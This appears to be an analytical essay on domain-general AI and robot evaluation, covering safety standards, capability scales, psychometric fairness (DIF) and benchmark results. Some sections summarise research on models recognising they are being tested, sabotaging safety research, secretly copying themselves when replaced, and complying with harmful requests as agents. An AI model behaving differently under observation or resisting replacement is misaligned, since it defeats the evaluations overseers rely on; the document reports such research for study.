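A good industrial robot would get a low generality score. On a test with 20 equally weighted tasks, a welding arm that succeeds 99.9% of the time on one task and cannot attempt the others scores 5%. A household robot that succeeds 40% of the time on all 20, including welding, scores 40%. But on a line that welds 1,000 parts a day, the arm would spoil about one part and the household robot about 600. The arm's score fairly reflects its generality but is very misleading about its quality.

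Testers would also need different evidence for the arm. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 welds takes about 3,000 welds without a failure. That production line can do this many in three days, but most humanoid trials could not feasibly repeat a task that often. The factory's own records may be better evidence than any common test.

If a buyer does care about flexibility, a fairer measure would be how long an engineer needs to set the arm up for a new part and how well the arm then works. This measure has no obvious equivalent for a chat model, because a user can give it a new task in a sentence.

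### Standards for each kind of machine

Different safety standards cover different types of robots and places of use. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), part 1 of ISO 10218, covers industrial robots and excludes service robots and consumer products. Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance themselves. ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots, does not apply to industrial settings, also according to BSI.

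A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap for self-balancing industrial robots with legs or wheels. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, an opinion article in the trade publication The Robot Report, states that it came out in May 2025. However, in June 2026 ISO's own page for the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, listed it as a committee draft still under review. The Serbian standards body's entry for it, ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*, lists it as a working draft on 21 June 2025, a month after Kolhar's publication date. DIN, the German standards body, gives January 2026 as the start of work on the European version.

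A buyer who relied on the article might therefore ask for a certificate that no humanoid could have had at the time. Even when ISO publishes the standard, it will apply to industrial workplaces, not to kitchens.

Standards for performance are separate. Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* reports that a group at ASTM, an American standards organisation, is developing a balance test for legged robots, including humanoids. ISO has drafted methods for measuring how legged service robots walk, but does not intend them for checking safety. The draft lets testers choose which aspects of walking to measure, so two humanoids tested under it could have no measurements in common.

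## What does a test lose when it is made abstract enough for every domain?

A safety standard for walking robots in factories can be precise because it doesn't have to cover other settings, such as kitchens. The designer of a domain-general test has to word each criterion broadly enough to fit every system. Tugui relies on this breadth when he claims that GROW-AI's games put no system at a disadvantage. The loss of precision is easiest to see in one criterion written at three levels of abstraction.

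| Criterion | Systems it fits | What the scenario writer and the grader still have to decide | What a high score predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the bowl on the stove after someone pushes the bowl 5 cm | A robot arm at that table | Almost nothing | Success at that table, after similar pushes |
| Reaches the original goal after something blocks the plan | Chat models, agents and robots | What blocks the plan, how many ways around it exist, and whether the system has to notice the block itself | Some skill at replanning, but not success in a given job |
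| Adapts to change | Anything, arguably including a thermostat | All of that, plus what counts as a change and what counts as adapting | Very little, unless the reader knows which scenarios the evaluators used |

The test varies between these rows in coverage, agreement and prediction, which don't always change together. Coverage is how much of the construct the scenarios sample. Agreement is whether different graders would give the same performance the same mark. Prediction is how well the score forecasts what the system will do in a particular use.

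The bowl test has almost no coverage but very good agreement, since anyone can see whether the bowl is on the stove. The wording of "adapts to change" has excellent coverage, but an evaluator who tests it with one scenario per system covers as little as the bowl test does. Graders also agree less. If a robot puts its tray down and waits for help, one grader may call that adapting and another may call it giving up.

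A general score can be very accurate and still not help a particular user much in predicting how a system will perform. Suppose a household robot's success rate averages 70% across all the kinds of change it could meet, with a standard deviation of 15 points. An evaluator who tests one randomly chosen kind of change, even with unlimited trials, will typically miss the average by about 15 points. If the evaluator tests 25 randomly chosen kinds, the typical error falls to about 3 points (15 divided by the square root of 25).

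A family may only want to know how well the robot works around a toddler who moves the chairs. The robot's score in their scenario is one draw from the same spread of scores, so even a perfect general score will typically differ from it by about 15 points. A score from one unrelated scenario would typically differ by about 21. For this family, the general test is better than the wrong specific test, but much worse than a test with chairs and a toddler, or someone imitating one.

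### The case for general scales

Some questions cover more than one use. In 2025, the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators to compare AI and robots with human skills. Each of the nine domains has a scale from 1 to 5. On the language scale, a keyword search is roughly level 1, Apple's Siri is a low level 2, and the large language models behind ChatGPT are at about level 3.

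The OECD's social interaction scale is abstract enough to compare very different systems. Three of its seven dimensions describe the social setting (embodiment, social memory and identity), and the other four describe skills (communication, handling emotion, social perception and social problem solving). The OECD places both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. It is hard to think of a concrete task that would compare the two sensibly, so a narrower scale could not include both.

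The shared level is a poor guide to what either system can do, though. The description of level 2 includes combining simple movements to express emotion, which ChatGPT 4o cannot do. The experts had to decide how much that mattered, and others might have decided differently. The experts also had few benchmarks and relied on examples of well-known systems. Agreement among experts would not fully solve this, because people tend to see social responsiveness in AI systems that lack it, as the OECD notes.

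On problem solving, the OECD places language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language, but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve. Keeping the two ratings separate is more informative than averaging them to 2. The ratings describe systems of GPT-4o's generation, so they are a poor guide to current models.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose replacing most of the expert judgement with tests. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs, including movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so in principle it applies to any architecture.

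The evaluation has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. The tasks should stay private to avoid data contamination, and an independent party should check both tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

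Scoring each faculty separately could help show whether a system failed a replanning test because it didn't notice the obstacle. Noticing the obstacle belongs to perception, finding another route to executive functions, and moving along it to generation. A system with poor perception and good planning would score low on the first and high on the second, provided that the tasks isolate each faculty. Such tasks are much easier to arrange for a language model than for a robot that can only attempt the whole job.

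Percentiles also depend on how much people differ from one another. Suppose 95% of people notice a moved chair at least 98 times in 100. A robot that notices it 97 times would be in the bottom 5% for that task. A chat model that solves 60% of some hard logic puzzles might beat 90% of people. The chat model would score far higher than the robot, even though it fails 40% of the time and the robot fails only 3% of the time.

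Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems and have not yet scored a real one. They say existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announces a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

### The case for testing one use at a time

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) reject general assurances of quality. They were responding to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought required a great deal of documentation but set no testable standard of quality. They want certification to require three things: a definition of the system's application domain precise enough to draw random samples from, a minimum performance based on the risks, and a test on fresh random samples.

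Their example is a knife for "cutting vegetables" that turns out to squash bent cucumbers. A better question would be how likely the knife is to fail when someone prepares a meal in a private European household. They point out that the answer would probably differ in a commercial kitchen or in China.

Suppose a robot that clears tables succeeds 95% of the time in tidy rooms and 60% of the time in cluttered ones. In homes where one room in ten is cluttered, its success rate is 91.5%. Where half the rooms are cluttered, it is 77.5%. If the minimum acceptable success rate is 90%, the robot is acceptable in the first group of homes but not in the second. A score for "adapts to change" cannot show this difference because nobody has specified how often each kind of change occurs.

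Nessler and colleagues also object to fixed test sets for certification, because once a test set has commercial value, nobody can rule out that information from it reaches the training process. They therefore want new samples drawn after training. This supports updating the scenarios, but only within one defined domain.

Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They say that cognitive tests do not replace testing the complete system in its intended use, which anyone deploying it must still do. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, while deployment tests help people decide whether to use it. This division is reasonable, but it means that even a good general profile is not enough for a buyer or a safety regulator to approve a system.

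An obvious objection to Nessler and colleagues is that a chat model has no single application domain, and testing every use separately would take enormous effort. They accept that the effort is large and often unavoidable. They allow some synthetic samples, and extra samples from critical situations, if the developer can justify them mathematically. They also admit that nobody can define a realistic domain with a formula, so the developer has to describe in words how to collect a random sample, clearly enough that outside engineers understand it the same way. People still have to agree, but on the description of the domain rather than on how to grade the performance, and they can settle that before the test.

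"The next Turing tests", a Policy Forum article in *Science* from August 2026, raises a different objection, rejecting human-likeness as the yardstick for AI. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, the article proposes three other standpoints. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right profile for a particular role. Partnership concerns whether working with it makes people more capable or leads them to lose skills. Systemicity concerns whether its use benefits society overall.

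Diversity would be a much better measure for a welding arm than a human percentile, since the arm doesn't need social cognition. Burnell and colleagues had already accepted in March that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. They kept the human comparison because a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That matters to a government that wants to know how much human work AI could take over, but not to the owner of a welding line.

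However, a test does not become more concrete when it stops comparing AI systems with humans. Long-term effects on people's skills or on society are at least as hard to grade as "adapts to change", and may take years to appear.

### Answers about behaviour, and behaviour

Designers of broad safety tests often use questionnaires because text is the cheapest way to present situations from every domain. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. They focus on tests of propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

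In one item they discuss, the model is a babysitter and can either expose a child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe. It is hard to imagine a current model choosing wrongly, or anyone learning much from the right answer. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young believe that better items would have the same underlying problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The safety of a system depends on how it behaves when people use it.
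2. People increasingly use language models as agents, inside a harness (or "scaffold", in their terms).
3. A questionnaire given to the model alone therefore shows how safe the agent is only if the model's answers match the agent's behaviour. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization.
4. The model and the agent differ in what they receive, what they can do, how long they interact with their surroundings and how the software structures their reasoning. Any of these could change the behaviour.
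5. The available evidence suggests that behaviour often does change.

They illustrate the difference in inputs with a scenario in which a company is about to replace its AI system. The questionnaire version explains the replacement, points out that the system could secretly copy itself and asks whether it would. The agent version is a screenful of office data that includes an email about the new model along with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and chat about research papers. Nothing in it points out that the system could copy itself or asks what it would do.

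As evidence, they cite experiments in which language models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. They also cite work in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and say the assumption remains an open empirical question.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that a simple scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not that they change what it is inclined to do. Even if all models behave worse as agents, a questionnaire could still rank them correctly. Researchers could test this by giving many models both the questionnaire and the agent tasks and measuring how closely the results correlate, much as psychologists check an extraversion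 questionnaire against how people behave.

Still, the burden of proof should be on the people who use the questionnaire. This matters especially for a domain-general test, which may present an ethical dilemma to a chat model as a written paragraph and to a humanoid as a real event. Comparing their scores would then mean comparing the chat model's answer with the humanoid's conduct.

### When the system recognises the test

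A simulated workplace lets evaluators watch an agent act, but the agent may realise that the workplace is not real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in an AI company.

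Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the users and the results of the tested model's tool calls. The standard version could include suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and copied its tools and way of managing context.

They checked realism by showing models pairs of transcripts and asking which was more likely to come from a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less test-like than standard Petri 74% of the time. On ordinary tasks taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But in the sabotage scenarios, the models still tended to pick out the simulated transcript.

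Realistic surroundings therefore helped, but the task still looked unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not ruin the test, because if the same tasks came up in real use, they would make the model suspicious there too, and its behaviour in the test would still be representative. The argument is good as long as the real tasks resemble the simulated ones, which is hard to check for situations that have not yet happened.

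Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. The study found no sabotage by any model, so it does not show that suspicion changed how they acted. But if suspicion does change behaviour, the same scenario would measure ordinary behaviour in systems that don't suspect a test, such as a welding arm, and behaviour under observation in those that do.

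A model can often guess the purpose of an abstract scenario, because a short, general description includes few details except those that matter to the test. Adding realistic detail would fix this, but it takes a lot of work. Souly and colleagues had to reconstruct a product to make one kind of job realistic, and a domain-general test would need similar work for every field.

### Rating each task by what it demands

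Evaluators may be able to keep concrete tasks and still draw general conclusions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the tasks unchanged and rates how much of each general ability a task requires.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for every level. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

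A model then answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

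Unlike an average score, this ability does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The profile can also explain failures. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

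Zhou and colleagues checked coverage, agreement and prediction separately, which few designers of general tests do. Existing benchmarks often had poor coverage. Most required no social or spatial reasoning, and a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable ability in several other areas. Five people who rated a sample of questions agreed well, averaging 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to their consensus.

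To test prediction, they trained a program for each of 15 language models on the demand ratings and that model's past results. Each program estimated its model's chance of answering a new question correctly. The table compares these programs with two others that used the wording of the questions. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

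| Where the new questions come from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the program has seen | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks it has not seen | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks it has not seen | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predict performance better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar tasks, but not on familiar ones. A benchmark average cannot rank the questions because it gives each one the same chance of being answered correctly. The result on unfamiliar tasks is the best evidence here that general abilities can predict performance on specific new tasks.

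The predictions are far from perfect. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the program ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. These results are from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

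All the questions were text, and all the systems were language models. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales do not cover robotics and invite others to extend them. Diao and colleagues' robot tests show why this extension is necessary. Most of the agents found the right object but often could not complete the task, which no rating of reasoning or knowledge would predict. New scales could cover grip, balance and reaction time, but a step that stops a wheeled robot is easy for one with legs, and a slippery floor may be harder for the legged robot. Each kind of body may need several scales of its own, and adding them would gradually make the set less general.

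### Spoilers, allergies and travel plans

NIST has tried to combine specific scenarios with general measures. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which five organisations entered seven applications, all chatbots. The three scenarios are ordinary, but NIST (2025) intends each to represent a wider risk.

| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | Wider risk |
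|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing the plot | Disclosing private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Respect allergies and preferences | Problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip without making up facts | Stating false information with confidence |

The most important of the several questions the scenarios share is whether the chatbot broke its guardrail, either by giving out something it should have withheld or by withholding something it should have given. This is a good general criterion because each scenario specifies what the chatbot may and may not say. But a test without private data can't show whether a chatbot that keeps quiet about the end of *Friends* would also protect a customer's address.

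NIST gives each chatbot a fixed set of prompts, has people try to break its guardrails (red teaming) and has people use it normally (field testing). Annotators judge the conversations, and the testers fill in questionnaires. A branching calculation, which *Branching Out* (2025) calls a measurement tree, combines the results into the Contextual Robustness Index. The index runs up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. NIST published three examples.

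| Application and scenario | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the highest of the other three. The fixed prompts gave the lowest risk for A and B and the highest for C, so they did not consistently indicate what happened with real users. A likely reason is that the fixed sets were tiny, with only three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. The testers' opinions count in red teaming and field testing but not in the fixed prompts, but that does not explain the pattern, because the annotators' scores alone show it too.

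Even these simple scenarios were sometimes hard to grade. Before NIST calibrated the judgements, annotators answered the guardrail question 741 times, and in 111 cases (15%) they could not tell whether the chatbot had broken the rule. NIST also chose which questions counted towards each general measure only after the testing. It plans to make this choice when it designs future tests, which is safer because people who have seen the results may choose the questions that make the results look better.

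NIST scored three chatbots with the same index but warns readers not to compare their overall scores, because each score comes from a different application and task. Readers therefore cannot conclude from the travel planner's 2.88 and the meal planner's 6.30 that the travel planner is safer.

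## Does the same score mean the same ability in different systems?

NIST's chatbots had different tasks, but even systems given the same task may not have comparable scores. A humanoid robot might plan better than a software agent and still get the same score because its tray sometimes slips.

### Equal ability, equal scores

Measurement invariance rules this out. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

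F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability that the test should measure, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the kind of system, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation has to hold for every score, level and kind of system. This means that if evaluators already knew a system's ability, learning that it was a robot would not help them predict its score. Robots may still score lower on average if they have less of the ability.

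Sühr and colleagues illustrate how the condition can fail with a simple model of a score:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the score at zero ability, λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is random error. Suppose agents have α = 20 and λ = 0.6, while robots have the same λ but lose 15 points at every level of ability because of their grippers, so their α is 5. At an ability of 60, an agent scores 56 on average and a robot 41. Comparing these scores would be unfair to robots, but we can still compare progress fairly because ten more units of ability add six points for both. Psychometricians use the term metric invariance for this weaker condition, in which λ must be equal but α can differ.

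If the robots instead have the same α as the agents but a λ of 0.3, the gap is 6 points at an ability of 20 and 18 points at an ability of 60, so no fixed correction can make the scores comparable.

### Looking for a biased item

Nobody can observe ability directly, so test designers usually look for problems one item at a time. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea of differential item functioning (DIF) to a 1979 definition by Scheuneman. An item is unbiased if people with the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. A common way to check this has four steps:

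1. Score every system on the other items in the test.
2. Sort the systems into groups with similar scores.
3. Within each group, compare how often each kind of system passes the item.
4. Combine the comparisons across the groups.

This is the Mantel-Haenszel method. Graziotin (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, lists logistic regression and item response theory as the main alternatives.

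In an invented example, 100 language agents and 100 robot systems have similar results on the other items, but 80 agents and 40 robots pass the item being checked. The agents' odds of passing are 80 to 20, or 4, and the robots' are 40 to 60, or about 0.67, so the odds ratio is 6. ETS treats a ratio above about 1.9 as large if the sample is big enough to support that conclusion.

Odds are more useful than percentages here because the same bias produces different percentage-point gaps at different levels of ability. Among stronger systems, pass rates of 96% and 80% also give an odds ratio of 6 (24 divided by 4), but the gap is 16 points instead of 40.

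A large ratio is a reason to inspect the item, but it does not prove bias. Graziotin's example of a biased question tests European programmers on code that uses imperial units. The units have nothing to do with programming skill, so the question should be changed. A replanning item in which the robot has to see a chair is harder to judge. If the designer counts noticing the chair as part of replanning, the item may reveal a real weakness.

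DIF can also change as test-takers learn. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) matched physics students by total score and found eight questions with large DIF, six favouring men and two favouring women. Only one question had large DIF in the same sample's results from before the course.

### When the other items are biased too

The odds ratio of 6 is evidence against the item only if the other items match the systems fairly. Suppose the item is fair and all the others are too easy for robots, perhaps because the robots' engineers had practised those scenarios. A robot then needs less ability than an agent to reach the same matching score. If the practice multiplied the robots' odds on each matching item by six, then under a standard model of test answers, a robot's odds on the fair item will be a sixth of those of the agent it matches. The evaluators would again see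 80% for agents and 40% for robots, and would wrongly conclude that the only fair item in the test was unfair.

The opposite mistake is more worrying for a domain-general test. If a slow interface divides the robots' odds of passing each item by six, robots and agents with the same total score will still pass each item equally often, so every odds ratio will be 1 and the test will look fair. DIF analysis can't detect a handicap that affects the whole test because it only finds items that behave differently from the rest.

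*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* explains that the best available measure of the ability is often the score on the test itself, which the test's producer controls. Designers can remove suspicious items and match the systems again, but this works only if most of the items were already fair. Evidence from outside the test would be better. For instance, evaluators could put the same controller in two bodies and see whether its score changes.

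Even with a fair set of matching items, a handful of robots would be too few to settle whether an item favours agents or robots. If eight of ten agents and two of five robots pass, the odds ratio is 6, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 64, so the item could strongly favour agents or slightly favour robots. With 100 of each and the same pass rates, the interval narrows to about 3 to 11.

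A similar difficulty arose with people in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, a 2026 validation of a student test. The study found moderate differential item functioning (DIF) by race on three questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant and they did not all favour the same group.

Running each robot 200 times would not help much, because the sample size here is the number of robots. More trials would measure five robots more precisely but provide little evidence about robots in general, especially if several share a controller. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, says researchers had rarely applied these methods to AI benchmarks partly because the methods need many test-takers. Mao and colleagues compared 18 systems on their household benchmark, a large number for robotics, but all 18 controlled the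 same robot.

### Model families and near ties

There are enough language models for this kind of analysis. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (September 2026), Zheng and Yang tested whether small leads on a leaderboard depend on questions that suit particular families of models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). They used published answers to five benchmarks, each answered by 1,823 to 5,000 models.

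They split the models in half, keeping all the models from each owner together. Using the first group, they adjusted for ability and kept the half of the questions in each subject and difficulty band on which the families differed least. They weighted these questions to preserve the original mix and used them to rank the models in the second group. Then they swapped the groups. For comparison, they made 1,000 random selections of questions with the same length and mix.

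The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. The table shows the results for pairs originally within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Swapped with low-DIF questions | Swapped with random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
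| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the original order were unrelated to the new one, about half the pairs would swap. The share on MMLU-Pro is close to that, so a lead of less than a point there barely helps predict the order on the low-DIF questions. On WinoGrande, using only the low-DIF questions made no more difference than using a random selection.

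Family explains only part of the effect. On the first four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about ten points more often than they did with random questions. The pattern remained under a different method of adjusting for ability, but the excess for pairs from different families fell from 17–29 points to 8–23. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results do not show that benchmarks generally favour Qwen or Llama.

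Zheng and Yang inferred the families from the models' names, which may mix up the effects of design, training data and the people who modified the models. They do not claim that the low-DIF half is a better test, since it may leave out real differences in ability. Their results are a good reason to ignore one-point leads among language models. The results do not show how large a lead between an agent and a robot would have to be to be meaningful, but one point would not be enough.

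### The same question in eleven languages

Domain-general testing also involves rewriting each task for different systems, and translation is a mild form of rewriting. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general knowledge questions in seven. The same models answered every version, so the groups in this study are versions of the test, not kinds of system.

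Each question had up to three estimated properties in each language: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (discrimination), and how easy it is to guess. Difficulty was the most stable across languages, and discrimination was the least stable. On the maths problems, agreement between the languages was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the questions.

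Even the difficulty of a question often changed with the language. To allow for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the questions as a common reference. After this correction, an average of 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, 69% of the knowledge questions were. Where difficulty shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points.

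The models' rankings stayed roughly the same despite these shifts. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the questions in one language by their difficulty and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full test in another language. For models not used in the estimates, the typical rank correlation was 0.95 for maths and 0.88 for general knowledge. A test can therefore rank systems in roughly the right order even when many of its questions change, at least if the same systems take both versions. That condition isn't met when a chat model takes the text version of a task and a robot takes the physical one.

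All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Both tests were translations from English, and four of the seven languages in the knowledge test were European. The correction also relies on the reference questions being fair, which is the same problem as with the matching items.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues apply the method to people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. These test-takers are very different, but they can answer the same written questions, which a welding arm cannot do.

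### Is there one ability to measure?

Matching systems on a single score makes sense only if the test measures one main ability. Sühr and colleagues doubt that benchmarks do this even for language models. They point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose extra training raises a model's law score by 10 points and lowers its chemistry score by 30. Its average over all these questions rises by about 4 points, but it would be absurd to say the model had become more intelligent.

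Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume measurement invariance between models with different training data. They do not claim to have proved that it always fails, and they accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models and tracking progress. They object to treating the scores as measurements of a trait such as intelligence. They point out that a heart rate monitor may also display a number when attached to a robot arm, which has no pulse.

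Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, are more optimistic that scores reflect a single ability. Language models share the training objective of predicting Internet text. Hardy and colleagues suggest that this objective is the main influence on performance on many benchmarks, even after the later training that makes the models useful assistants. If so, a model that does well on one sound question should tend to do well on the others, and a question that breaks this pattern may have a wrong answer key.

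There is good evidence that language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for the first component in a separate analysis.

But a common pattern may partly reflect the models' size and how much computing was used to train them. *BenchScope* (2026) found that, within one size class, models that scored higher on a test of competition maths tended to score lower on a test of reasoning about stories (a correlation of −0.64). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a second pattern, common among Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and maths.

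The two positions are partly compatible, because a dominant ability does not guarantee that every question is fair. Hardy and colleagues explicitly leave DIF out of their study. The models in Zheng and Yang's five families all learned to predict text, but questions that favoured particular families in one half of the models tended to favour the same families in the other half, so a shared training objective evidently does not remove such differences.

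It helps even less with systems that learned in other ways. A robot policy that imitates recorded movements learns to predict actions, and a scripted arm has not learned anything. A humanoid that uses a language model as its planner may share part of the ability, but its balance does not come from that model. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a learned policy coped better with disturbances than a coding agent but was much worse at finding out what needed doing. A single ability would not easily explain this result, although differences in access to the tasks might.

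Researchers would need to test many systems of each kind to find out whether the same score means the same ability. Finding a strong common factor among agents and another among robots would not be enough, because the two factors could reflect different abilities.

### Opposite profiles, similar totals

Systems of the same kind can get similar total scores for very different reasons. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests language agents in simulated applications for businesses, consumers and employees. Its harder set has 644 tasks, which the table divides first by setting and then by type. The task counts for the three settings are calculated from the published percentages.

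| | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 644 | 58.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Business | 323 | 60.7% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| Consumer | 215 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| Employee | 106 | 48.1% | 58.5% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Conversation with a simulated user | 354 | 57.3% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Single request | 200 | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.0% | 69.0% |
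| Scheduling, allocation and similar problems | 60 | 56.7% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| Procedures with branches and loops | 30 | 63.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is two points ahead of GPT-5.5 overall but ten points behind on employee tasks. A company that wants an agent for its staff might therefore choose the wrong model if it looked only at the overall score. The ten-point gap is only 11 tasks, however, and could be due to chance.

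The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 is much stronger. Their totals differ by only two tasks out of 644, but Sol solved 39 of the 60 scheduling and allocation problems, while GLM solved 16. GLM did better on the 200 single requests, solving 138 to Sol's 118. If the benchmark had contained 200 scheduling and allocation problems and 60 single requests, the same success rates would have put Sol about 11 percentage points ahead overall.

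The two models' totals are so similar that they count as almost perfectly matched for DIF, and the odds ratio on the scheduling problems is 5.1. That is nearly as large as in the invented example, but the obvious explanation is that Sol is better at scheduling. Removing those problems as biased would hide a real difference. If they stay in the test, the ranking depends partly on how many of them the designer chose to include.

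### A weak robot can change the winner

Designers could try to avoid arbitrary scales by ranking the systems on each task and combining the rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the systems are the candidates and the tasks are the voters. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow then applies. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) names its four conditions, which for a benchmark mean the following:

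- The method works for any set of task rankings.
- If every task puts system A above system B, the combined ranking does too.
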